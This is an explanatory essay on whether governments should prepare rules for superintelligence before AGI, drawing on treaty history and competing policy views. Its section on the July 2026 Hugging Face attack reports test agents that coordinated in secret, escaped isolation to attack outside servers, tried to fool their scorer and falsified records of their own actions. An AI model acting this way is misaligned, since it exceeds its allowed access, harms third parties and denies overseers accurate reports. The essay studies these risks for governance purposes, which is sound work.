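# Governing superintelligence in advance: whether to prepare for it together with AGI, and which international frameworks could do it

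## What AGI and superintelligence are, and which of their risks cross borders

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly all the cognitive work that humans can. Superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans, or whole human organisations, in nearly all cognitive work. Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build AGI, and a few prominent executives think it already exists. Nobody has built a superintelligence. Treaties usually take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might follow AGI quickly, so governments, companies and researchers disagree over whether to prepare rules for superintelligence before AGI arrives, and over which international arrangement could be used for them. Some of that disagreement arises because people mean quite different things by "AGI".

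### Where the line runs

In an interview with Big Technology, Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, "and I mean all", including the ability to devise a new theory of physics as Einstein did. He has also proposed a test, which Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reported from a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The test is to train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

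Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, sets a much lower threshold for AGI. His scale, as The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes it, begins with "Minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and superintelligence lies beyond that. A system would count as Minimal AGI if it passed a broad suite of ordinary human tasks and if teams of people, with months to search and full access to its workings, could find no weak point. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after Minimal AGI, so during those years AGI would exist by his standard but not by Hassabis's.

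Most writers on superintelligence start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) described it as a general intellect far better than "the best human brains" in every area of thought that matters. A 1997 version, which TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala quote in a reference entry on the term, also mentions general wisdom and social skills, so a machine that excelled only at mathematics would not qualify.

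The distance from AGI to superintelligence depends on which of these definitions is used. A machine that met Hassabis's standard would equal the best humans at everything, and it could also run faster than a brain and in many copies, so it would already be close to Bostrom's threshold. A machine that only just met Legg's lower standard would still be far from it. People who agree on every fact about the technology could therefore disagree about whether superintelligence will come a month or ten years after AGI.

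*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), places AGI and superintelligence on a continuum of average performance across all tasks that a computer could in principle set. It defines AGI as performing at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Its bar for superintelligence is far higher than Bostrom's. A superintelligent system should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and should do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. A system that only matches experts at everything falls between the two, in a region the paper leaves unnamed. The researchers add that current models already surpass humans in many respects, so the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks.

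It is also unclear what counts as one system. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) argue in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that AGI may arrive as societies of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer) whose joint capacities exceed those of any single model. If a million copies of a human-level system can together outperform a research field, the threshold for superintelligence may depend on how many copies someone can afford to run, and a rule that covers only individual models would miss it.

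A rule that takes effect "when AGI arrives" would be hard to apply, because no recognized authority exists to settle whether it has. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Legg called such declarations premature the same month.

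As of December 2026, AI systems do some expert work that few people could match. Genewein and colleagues report that AI has proved a result about the equations of fluid flow (the forced Navier–Stokes problem), translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, where an agent must explore unfamiliar environments and work out their goals without instructions. AGI Society reports that the model scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. Google DeepMind's leaders wrote in September that AI systems still failed at some basic tasks, but that they expected those gaps to close soon.

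US government documents have made the term "superintelligence" more ambiguous. On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that these documents would from then on call AI "Super Intelligence", saying that "artificial" made the technology sound fake (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). About a week later the administration directed federal agencies to make the replacement in all official documents (The News International, 2026, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'*). As recently as June, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) still had "Advanced Artificial Intelligence" in its title. An American document about "Super Intelligence" may therefore concern an ordinary chatbot. This could do real harm in a negotiation, because the US might read a clause that leaves superintelligence undefined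 as covering every AI product on the market, while another government might read it as covering nothing that yet exists.

### Four risks that no state can contain alone

Governments already regulate many effects of AI at home, such as job losses. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) lists serious economic disruption among AI's main risks. Trade would spread some of that disruption, but a government can still do a good deal about it through its own taxes and welfare system. Four other risks are harder to handle from inside one country.

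Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot stop or correct them. This risk crosses borders because the system itself can. Genewein and colleagues note that an AI can run on any sufficiently powerful digital computer and that anyone can copy it without loss, including its memory. A government could switch off every data centre on its territory and still face copies running elsewhere. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, adds to the worry.

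Misuse occurs when an AI system does what its user wants and the user wants to cause harm, for example by attacking a power grid or making a pathogen. A cyberattack can reach its target through networks that cross borders, and an engineered disease would spread abroad with its carriers. AI models can cross borders too. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) warns that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon match the hacking abilities of OpenAI's own. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, strict rules in one country do little to stop a user in another from misusing it.

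A race could lead to conflict even without a malfunction or a criminal, if governments believe that the lead will be decisive. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins", Trump said at the UN, in a remark Stan quotes from Fox News. A government that thinks this way has a reason to cut safety testing if it is ahead, and to consider sabotage or force if it is behind. The fear this creates crosses borders, and one state cannot remove it by its own good behaviour, because a country that slows down alone may encourage its rival to hurry. Two states convinced that superintelligence was near could fight over it even if it turned out to be decades away.

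If the technology worked exactly as its owners wished, it would concentrate power. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be extremely good at developing weapons, at strategy, and at persuading and manipulating people. A company or government that alone controlled such a system could dominate people far outside its own jurisdiction. Those people would lack even the courts and elections that citizens of the controlling country might fall back on. The evidence for this risk is thinner than for the other three, because the argument rests mostly on the definition of superintelligence. Reducing this risk can also conflict with reducing the others, since measures that slow some developers for the sake of safety can hand power to those who do not slow down. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives as one reason for building AI at all that abstaining would leave the technology to authoritarian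 powers.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Loss of control was largely a theoretical subject until recently. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face without any human telling them to. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for developers in many countries.

OpenAI was running AI agents through ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises in which an agent has to exploit a software weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. The company had relaxed its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it intended the agents to work offline and separately. Some exercises may have had no solution. Among the 898 exercises, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the exercises that the agents later discussed with each other came from those 198. Stuck agents found a way to leave each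 other messages in an internal software service, reached the internet, and over several days began attacking outside systems.

The agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. At Hugging Face, they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also took over part of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

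The fullest outside account comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents shared more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents ran experiments that put their own task at risk to gain information for the group. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. In their recorded reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack lay outside the assignment, and they went ahead. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR assessed, agents had falsified parts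 of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale. The effort was pointless because OpenAI had never switched on the check on their methods that the agents were trying to get past.

METR acknowledges that these findings have limits. The records were so long that the investigators had often unreliable AI agents read much of them, and some of the communication was missing from the data. Still, the main facts also appear in OpenAI's account, and OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate them.

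OpenAI could stop the agents, and began to do so once it understood what was happening, so this was not a full loss of control. But it was slow to understand. One internal team had noticed in late May that agents were leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected its own agents to it on 20 July and said so publicly the next day, so for five days the public knew about the attack but not its source. That gap could have been dangerous if the target had been a foreign ministry during a crisis, and the agents' method did not depend on which country a server was in.

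Amodei acknowledges that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm with greater abilities could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a rival executive's forecast, not a finding of the investigation. There is better evidence that the problem reaches beyond one company. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies in which agents defied their developers' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

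OpenAI had most of the say in the inquiry. It invited the investigators, set the dates they could examine and kept the right to redact non-public information. METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It says the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions beyond what its report marks. It also concedes that it made some drafting choices partly to avoid scaring companies away from future investigations. The arrangement was between a company and two research groups, and no public authority was a party to it.

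International bodies became involved two months later, but only to talk. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a release from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, reports that during the week of the UN General Assembly in September, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. None of this gave any government the right to inspect or halt a test in another country.

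### What kinds of agreement could bind whom

States would normally need a treaty to create such a right. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it. It does not usually bind companies directly, so each state has to pass and enforce its own laws to make OpenAI or a Chinese developer comply. There is no international police force, so the parties enforce a treaty against each other through protest, sanctions or the withdrawal of benefits. Some treaties also set up an agency that inspects and reports violations. Most treaties let a state leave after giving notice.

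A framework convention is also a legally binding treaty, but it requires little at first. It sets goals, creates institutions and leaves detailed duties to later protocols, which bind only the states that accept them. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer required no cuts to any chemical; the Montreal Protocol added those two years later. States can sign a framework convention early, while the science is still unsettled, but they may never agree on a protocol.

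Voluntary commitments are public promises by states or companies that no law or treaty enforces. One example is the accord that Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which Trump called "morally binding", The News International reported. The main pressure to keep such promises is the risk to a signatory's reputation, and it works best when outsiders can see whether the signatory has kept its word.

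A technical standard is a detailed specification, for instance of how to isolate AI agents during a dangerous test or what an incident report must contain. Engineers and officials write standards in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, which cannot punish anyone for ignoring them. A standard becomes binding when a law, a government contract or an insurer requires compliance, and the regulator, the customer or the insurer then enforces it. A standard for isolating agents might well have prevented the events of July, but OpenAI would have had to follow it only if a regulator, a customer or an insurer had insisted.

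## The case for governing superintelligence now, together with AGI

Supporters of early rules for superintelligence do not have to believe that it is certain or close. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The gap between AGI and superintelligence may be short.
2. States usually need years to agree on international rules and bring them into force.
3. Once AGI exists, the leading states and companies may hold too much power, and know too well what they stand to gain, to accept limits.
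4. Some mistakes on the way to superintelligence could be impossible to undo.
5. Therefore governments should start preparing rules for superintelligence before AGI arrives.

If superintelligence follows AGI quickly and diplomacy is slow, negotiators who begin when AGI arrives would finish too late. The worry about power and interests is a separate argument, and it would hold even if the gap lasted decades. Both arguments depend on the claim that mistakes could be irreversible, since governments could otherwise regulate late and repair the damage. Supporters also assume, often without saying so, that people can write useful rules for a technology nobody has built.

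### Rules for superintelligence, or for the road to it

Advocates of early action disagree about what the rules should cover, and some want rules for superintelligence itself. A well-known early proposal is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of the company's founders. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. Because the technology might threaten humanity's existence, they wrote, "we can't just be reactive".

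They suggested that major governments set up a project that existing efforts would join, or that developers agree to limit how much the most advanced systems improve each year. An international authority, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear facilities, would inspect and audit any effort above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could restrict how that effort's systems were used. Companies could voluntarily adopt some of the requirements the authority was likely to set, and individual countries could then impose them. Systems below the threshold would need no licences or audits. The three founders thought the AI of 2023 posed risks similar to those of other internet technologies, and feared that strict rules for it would distract from the larger danger of superintelligence.

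They did not propose to prevent superintelligence. They thought that doing so would take something like global surveillance and might fail even then. Others have since proposed prevention. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft agreement under which the US and China would lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence.

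Jerome Glenn, who leads the Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers, would start with AGI. In the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he compares today's narrow AI to young children, whose parents decide their clothes and bedtimes, AGI to teenagers, whom parents can partly control, and superintelligence to adults, whom parents can't control. Glenn thinks governments must concentrate on the passage from narrow AI to AGI, just as parents who want to raise good adults must pay attention to the passage from childhood to adolescence. He wants the UN General Assembly to hold a session on AGI and consider measures including a framework convention and an agency.

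The analogy assumes that superintelligence would develop from an AGI that had been governed, which Glenn needs to show. A teenager and the later adult are the same person, but a superintelligence could be a new system from a company that had ignored every rule for AGI. Glenn's argument also depends partly on his definition. He describes superintelligence as setting its own goals and acting independently of human control, so rules addressed to it would by definition come too late. Bostrom defines it only by ability, which leaves open whether people could control it.

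A better reason to expect early choices to last comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), which argues that norms for the character of AI systems could carry over to superintelligent advisers. Developers are already deciding, for example, whether a system should flatter politicians and whether it should refuse to help with a power grab. If AGI systems design their successors, these decisions could matter even more.

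The Millennium Project asked a panel how to govern AGI through a Delphi survey, in which participants can read each other's comments and revise their answers. *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports that 338 people from 65 countries signed in during the last weeks of 2023, and 229 answered at least one question. The project recruited them through its own branches and contacts. The AI researcher Stuart Russell took part, as did international lawyers, former officials, business consultants and science-fiction writers. About 39% of the panel came from Europe and 3% from Africa.

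No design had strong support from the panel. The most popular was a body of governments, companies, academics and civil groups that would use narrow AI systems to monitor AGI, and 51% rated its likely effectiveness high or very high. A UN agency that shared its work with existing UN and trade bodies got 47%, and a decentralised AGI that nobody owned got 45%. A plan to keep the most powerful chips in internationally supervised computing centres got 42%, though 36% rated it low or very low. A UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI came last with 41%. Participants agreed more about safeguards. Seventy per cent gave one of the two top scores to an off switch for any AGI that broke its operating rules, and 59% did so for monitoring that would warn of an emerging superintelligence.

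These ratings show what a self-selected group of interested people thought might work. They give little support to Glenn's main claim, because the organisers did not ask the panel about it. The organisers stated in their summary that how the move to AGI was handled would probably shape the move to superintelligence, and they asked the panel only how to handle the move to AGI.

### How much of a head start treaties need

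Past treaties give a rough idea of how early negotiators would have to begin. The table shows the number of calendar years from an early formal proposal to the treaty's entry into force. The last three columns subtract three possible gaps between AGI and superintelligence from that number, which gives how many years before AGI the proposal would have to come.

| Treaty | Proposal | In force | Years | Head start, 1-year gap | Head start, 3-year gap | Head start, 10-year gap |
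|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 | 1970 | 12 | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1969 | 1997 | 28 | 27 | 25 | 18 |
| Montreal Protocol | 1983 | 1989 | 6 | 5 | 3 | none |

The starting dates are debatable. The counts in the table start from Ireland's call at the UN to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, a Soviet-bloc draft that covered both biological and chemical weapons, and a Nordic proposal to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Negotiators in Geneva did not form a working group devoted to chemical weapons until 1980, and counting from then gives 17 years instead of 28. On the other hand, a treaty can be in force without the states that matter most. China and France, both nuclear powers, did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992.

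Still, the timing argument does not depend on superintelligence following AGI within months. If talks had started when AGI arrived, none of the three treaties would have been ready within three years, and only the Montreal Protocol would have been ready within ten.

These figures can overstate the time diplomats need to write a treaty, though, because they may include years when governments did not want the deal on offer. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 came ten years after the first proposals, but only sixteen months after the US and the Soviet Union submitted drafts. For most of that decade, at least one of them did not want the deal on offer. An early start on superintelligence would save time only if it made governments willing sooner, or gave them facts, draft texts and institutions they could use once they were willing.

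Governments can also act without a treaty. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) conclude from a long historical survey that an agreement's legal status has almost no bearing on its success. For example, members of the Australia Group have informally restricted exports useful for chemical and biological weapons since 1985. AI might also speed up negotiation. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI delegates that exchange secret information, work out a deal and then forget everything except the deal. But they doubt that even superintelligence would necessarily make treaties much faster. The table also probably makes treaties look quicker to reach than they are, because it leaves out every proposal that never became one.

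### Bargaining before anyone has won

The philosopher John Rawls asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their place in society. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply this "veil of ignorance" to the race for superintelligence. The US and China could agree now, before either knows who will win, that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to share.

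The example depends on risk aversion, since both options have the same average value. Suppose a government values a share of the world's resources by the square root of its size, so that a quarter of everything is worth half as much as the whole. A government with a 20% chance of winning would then settle for a guaranteed 4%, and a rival with an 80% chance would settle for 64%. Those demands add up to 68%, which leaves 32% to bargain over. If both governments think they have an 80% chance, each insists on 64% and no division can satisfy both. Under the square-root assumption, agreement becomes impossible once both sides put their own chances above about 71%.

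Besides not knowing who will win, the governments have to admit to themselves that they may lose. They can already compare their AI models and chip supplies, which leaves them less uncertain about the outcome, and national pride could reduce that uncertainty further.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a related problem in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete stop to top speed, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction *g* of top speed. If the more capable firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at a lower rate β with its rival's.

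Suppose the firms are level with each other and with safety knowledge. Each does at least as well if both keep to the safe speed as if both race, provided the risk from racing, expressed as a constant rate, is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), the extra profit growth they get by racing. For instance, if profits would grow by 10% a year at top speed and safety knowledge moved at half that speed, both firms would do better keeping to the safe speed if the risk were above 5% a year.

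In the model's cooperative equilibrium, firms that are tied can pause together, but a firm that has fallen behind always races to catch up. This is a reason to agree while rivals are close. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. The leader may still stop and wait, since a disaster would hurt it too. The model also has no point at which one firm gains lasting power over the other, the outcome that most worries people who want an early agreement. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the US and China, but they built the model for companies that maximise profit.

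A state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could break its promise to share, and the loser might be unable to stop it. A sharing agreement made while the winner is still unknown is therefore worth little unless it limits what each side can do, and lets the other side check, before either has won. Building the trust for such an agreement takes time. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on role-playing games about AI races, links the best outcomes to early recognition of the problem and years of trust-building before a treaty. This evidence is suggestive at most, because players in a game risk nothing real.

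### Mistakes that later rules could not repair

Some people argue that the only thing worth preparing now is the technical work of making AI safe. They reason that if superintelligence does not share human goals, it will take over and no treaty will matter, but that if it does share them, people can ask it to solve whatever problems remain.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can wait for superintelligence. It makes little sense, for instance, to search for new drugs by hand on a huge scale today if AI will soon do it far better. But waiting fails if the harm comes before superintelligence can help. A small group could use less advanced AI to seize a country or an AI company, and would then control the superintelligence that everyone else had hoped to consult. Waiting also fails if an opportunity closes early. For example, a state might lose its bargaining power before it asks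 for a share. Finally, a superintelligence could give excellent advice that a president is reluctant to follow.

Rules can also be hard to undo. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the Outer Space Treaty has stood effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years, and take this as a reason to get involved while governments are still writing the rules. It is equally a reason to fear bad rules. Bad rules are still the lesser danger, because states can amend or leave a treaty, but nobody could reverse a successful AI takeover. The difference is smaller if the treaty gives a single project or agency control of advanced AI.

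Judging by the table, the case for early preparation does not require a very short gap between AGI and superintelligence, but it does require that mistakes be irreversible. It depends most on the claim that agreement will get harder after AGI, for which there is little evidence. The bargaining argument supports that claim in theory, but the history of the ban on blinding lasers is partly evidence against it.

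### Rules made before the technology was in use

In 1986, Sweden and Switzerland tried to get an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. According to Doswald-Beck (1996), *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, a few states interested in such weapons opposed this, and most of the others thought the weapons were science fiction. (Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* dates the first Swedish proposal to 1973.) The International Committee of the Red Cross, Doswald-Beck's employer, then held four meetings of experts to establish what the lasers could do and how battlefield blindness affects people. The US still opposed any new agreement in January 1995.

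That spring a Chinese company offered for sale a portable laser that could injure an enemy's eyes, and the US was about to manufacture a rifle-mounted one that could blind people up to a kilometre away. The news ended the indifference of many governments, rather than dooming the ban as it might have, because they could now see that the weapons were real and would spread. Human Rights Watch published details of the American programmes, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary. The Pentagon changed its position on 1 September. Six weeks later a conference adopted the ban as a protocol to an existing framework convention on inhumane weapons, and it took effect in July 1998.

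Governments therefore became more willing to agree as the technology came closer, but they still acted before any army depended on it. They could move so quickly because others had already gathered the medical evidence, and a convention already existed to which they could attach a new protocol. This supports preparing early much more than it supports setting detailed rules early.

The Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the Moon, also became possible only when the timing was right. *Outer Space Treaty*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), traces it to a 1957 US proposal for international checks on the testing of space objects. The Soviet Union refused because it was about to launch its first satellite, and later made any deal conditional on the removal of American missile bases abroad. After the two countries signed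 a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, the Soviet Union dropped that condition, and the UN General Assembly unanimously called on states to keep such weapons out of space. The US could accept this without inspections because its own tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit.

The US also had a selfish motive. *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, describes early advice that a favourable political setting for spy satellites mattered as much as the satellites themselves, and the treaty left those satellites legal.

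One objection is that both agreements banned things that few states wanted. This is largely true of space. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that both blocs already thought space should be off limits for weapons, and that their dispute was about American bases. The objection is less true of lasers, since today's two largest military powers both had blinding lasers on sale or close to it. But states lost little by giving them up. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, points out that armies could still use lasers to aim or to dazzle an enemy temporarily, and that they understood exactly what they were renouncing. The protocol is also weak. FAS observes that it allows states to develop and stockpile the weapons and provides for no verification.

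Crootof lists twelve features that make a ban on a weapon more likely to succeed, including that the weapon is ineffective, familiar, replaceable and unlikely to disrupt society. Superintelligence would have none of these four features. Scharre and Lamberth likewise find that military value matters most when states decide whether to give up a weapon.

Autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision, are a closer comparison, because powerful states want them. States agreed to discuss these weapons in 2013, under the same convention that produced the laser ban, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Thirteen years later, they have not agreed on a ban. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that at a meeting in November 2026, about 100 countries wanted binding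 rules, the US, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the meeting ended with a promise of more talks. Starting early has not helped much, and several of these states have used such weapons in the meantime.

States have sometimes renounced useful weapons. Gas has value in battle, if only because it forces the enemy to fight in masks, yet most armies have avoided it. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this restraint to the suffering gas causes and to the fear that the enemy will retaliate with it. Fear of retaliation would restrain the first state with a superintelligence only if its rivals could still hurt it, which is another reason to reach an agreement before anyone builds a superintelligence.

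Even willing governments can write the wrong rules. In 1899, delegates at The Hague banned weapons dropped from balloons, expanding bullets and gas-filled projectiles. They were right that these would cause trouble, but they did not foresee how hard it would be to defend against air attacks, and their ban did not cover gas released from canisters, which Germany used in the First World War. Scharre and Lamberth recommend that advance rules address a technology's purpose and avoid details that may change. One such detail is a compute threshold, which applies a rule to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Better algorithms could make it obsolete. A rule that no one may deploy a system they cannot reliably shut down might last longer, though inspectors would still need some way to test for compliance.

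Agreement could be easier for superintelligence than for gas or lasers in one respect, because an army can expect to control a blinding laser, while a government may expect to lose control of a superintelligence. That government would have a reason to want nobody to build one, itself included, however great the military value would otherwise be. A government that trusts its own engineers to keep control has no such reason, and it may see an early treaty mainly as a way for its rivals to catch up.

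## The case for waiting and governing the systems that exist

Some people who expect AI to change the world would still wait to write rules for superintelligence. They think that governments know too little about it to regulate it well, and already have enough to do governing the systems in use. The fullest statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so they do not use "normal" to mean trivial.

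### Slow adoption and ordinary controls

A new AI method affects society only after companies build products on it, people start using them, and organisations rearrange their work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes have serious consequences, sometimes for good reason. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had been trained partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

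Because of this delay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, people can control AI when they put it to use, however fast the laboratories move. They reject the usual idea of superintelligence because people who work with AI gain abilities from it too. They care more about power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Many safety researchers assume that very capable systems will acquire power, and so try to give them the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead try to keep the systems from acquiring it, using methods engineers already have: limiting access to what a task requires, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and reversible actions. They also expect companies to try a system on small decisions before large ones, so one that takes instructions dangerously literally would fail early.

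For the dangers that remain, they prefer resilience to non-proliferation. Resilience is the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, while non-proliferation uses licences, export controls or bans on openly published models to limit who can obtain powerful AI. Many organisations already know how to build capable models and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would have to keep tightening the restrictions. The restrictions could also fail all at once. If someone stole a model, a society that had relied on a few companies to guard the technology would be unprepared. An email filter could still stop a fraudulent message, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

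The essay leaves out military AI. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to apply it to treaties between military rivals.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is an awkward case for this view. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI does its good and its harm when people deploy it, but OpenAI was only testing the agents involved. But ordinary precautions, such as isolating the agents properly, might well have prevented it. The attack is good evidence that rules have to cover what happens inside laboratories, but weaker evidence that people cannot keep control.

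The two researchers conceded some points in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had discussed their essay in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). By their account, Thompson agrees with them about jobs but thinks the danger of cyberattacks and engineered diseases justifies extraordinary restrictions on AI companies. They acknowledge that slow adoption doesn't protect against attackers, who don't have to reorganise a company first, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk. But they think restrictions would gain only a few months, because openly published models are only months behind the best closed ones, and that governments should use those months to strengthen defences.

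They also admit that governments have done little to build resilience. It takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict a few companies by decree. This is a problem for their argument because resilience is the better policy only if somebody carries it out.

Over the same period, recursive self-improvement has become the main exception to their view. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that it would not lead to superintelligence, because a better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the system. They added in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if someone achieved recursive self-improvement. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the framework was correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement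 broke the pattern, though he was not very worried about it.

That September, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its work AI does, Narayanan noted that many software companies still needed programmers even though AI wrote nearly all their code. He expected AI research to go the same way, with people doing whatever nobody can specify as a task. He thought this human bottleneck was essential for staying in control, and that a closed loop in which AI systems improved AI systems by themselves could remove it. He called that loop a more important and more tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds or superintelligence.

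A rule against closing the loop would govern how companies develop AI, and governments would have to make it before anyone had closed the loop. That is quite close to what some supporters of early action want. The remaining disagreement is about urgency. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, predicts such a loop within two to ten years and argues that it would make all the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe irrelevant.

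### The dilemma of control

Narayanan and Kapoor write that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for factories but could not have predicted computers. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or even whether it is possible, and that AI companies avoid the problem by claiming their models will solve it. If he is right, lawmakers cannot tell which features of such a system to regulate.

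Regulators have trouble choosing the right features to regulate even for systems that exist. Kevin Frazier, a law researcher at the University of Texas, warns in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (2026) that the definitions of AI in many American bills may not fit future models. Earlier in 2026, Amodei described the same problem with Anthropic's voluntary safety policy in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that when the company commits itself to a fixed list of requirements for future models, items that turn out to matter very little are likely to take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. A company can rewrite its own policy much more easily than a legislature can amend a law, and changing a treaty ratified by more than a hundred states would be harder still.

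In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can still change its course, but they do not yet know its effects. By the time they do, so many businesses, habits and investments depend on the technology that changing it is difficult and expensive. Social media is an example of the second half of the dilemma. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the companies arguably neglected the safety of their recommendation algorithms and that regulators acted slowly, partly because it is hard to prove which harms the algorithms caused.

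People who would wait can cite the dilemma because little is known early on, and people who would act now can cite it because governing becomes harder later. The risk of irreversible mistakes favours acting early on superintelligence, but only if the early rule has some chance of working. A treaty aimed at the wrong thing would leave the danger in place and might persuade governments that they had dealt with it.

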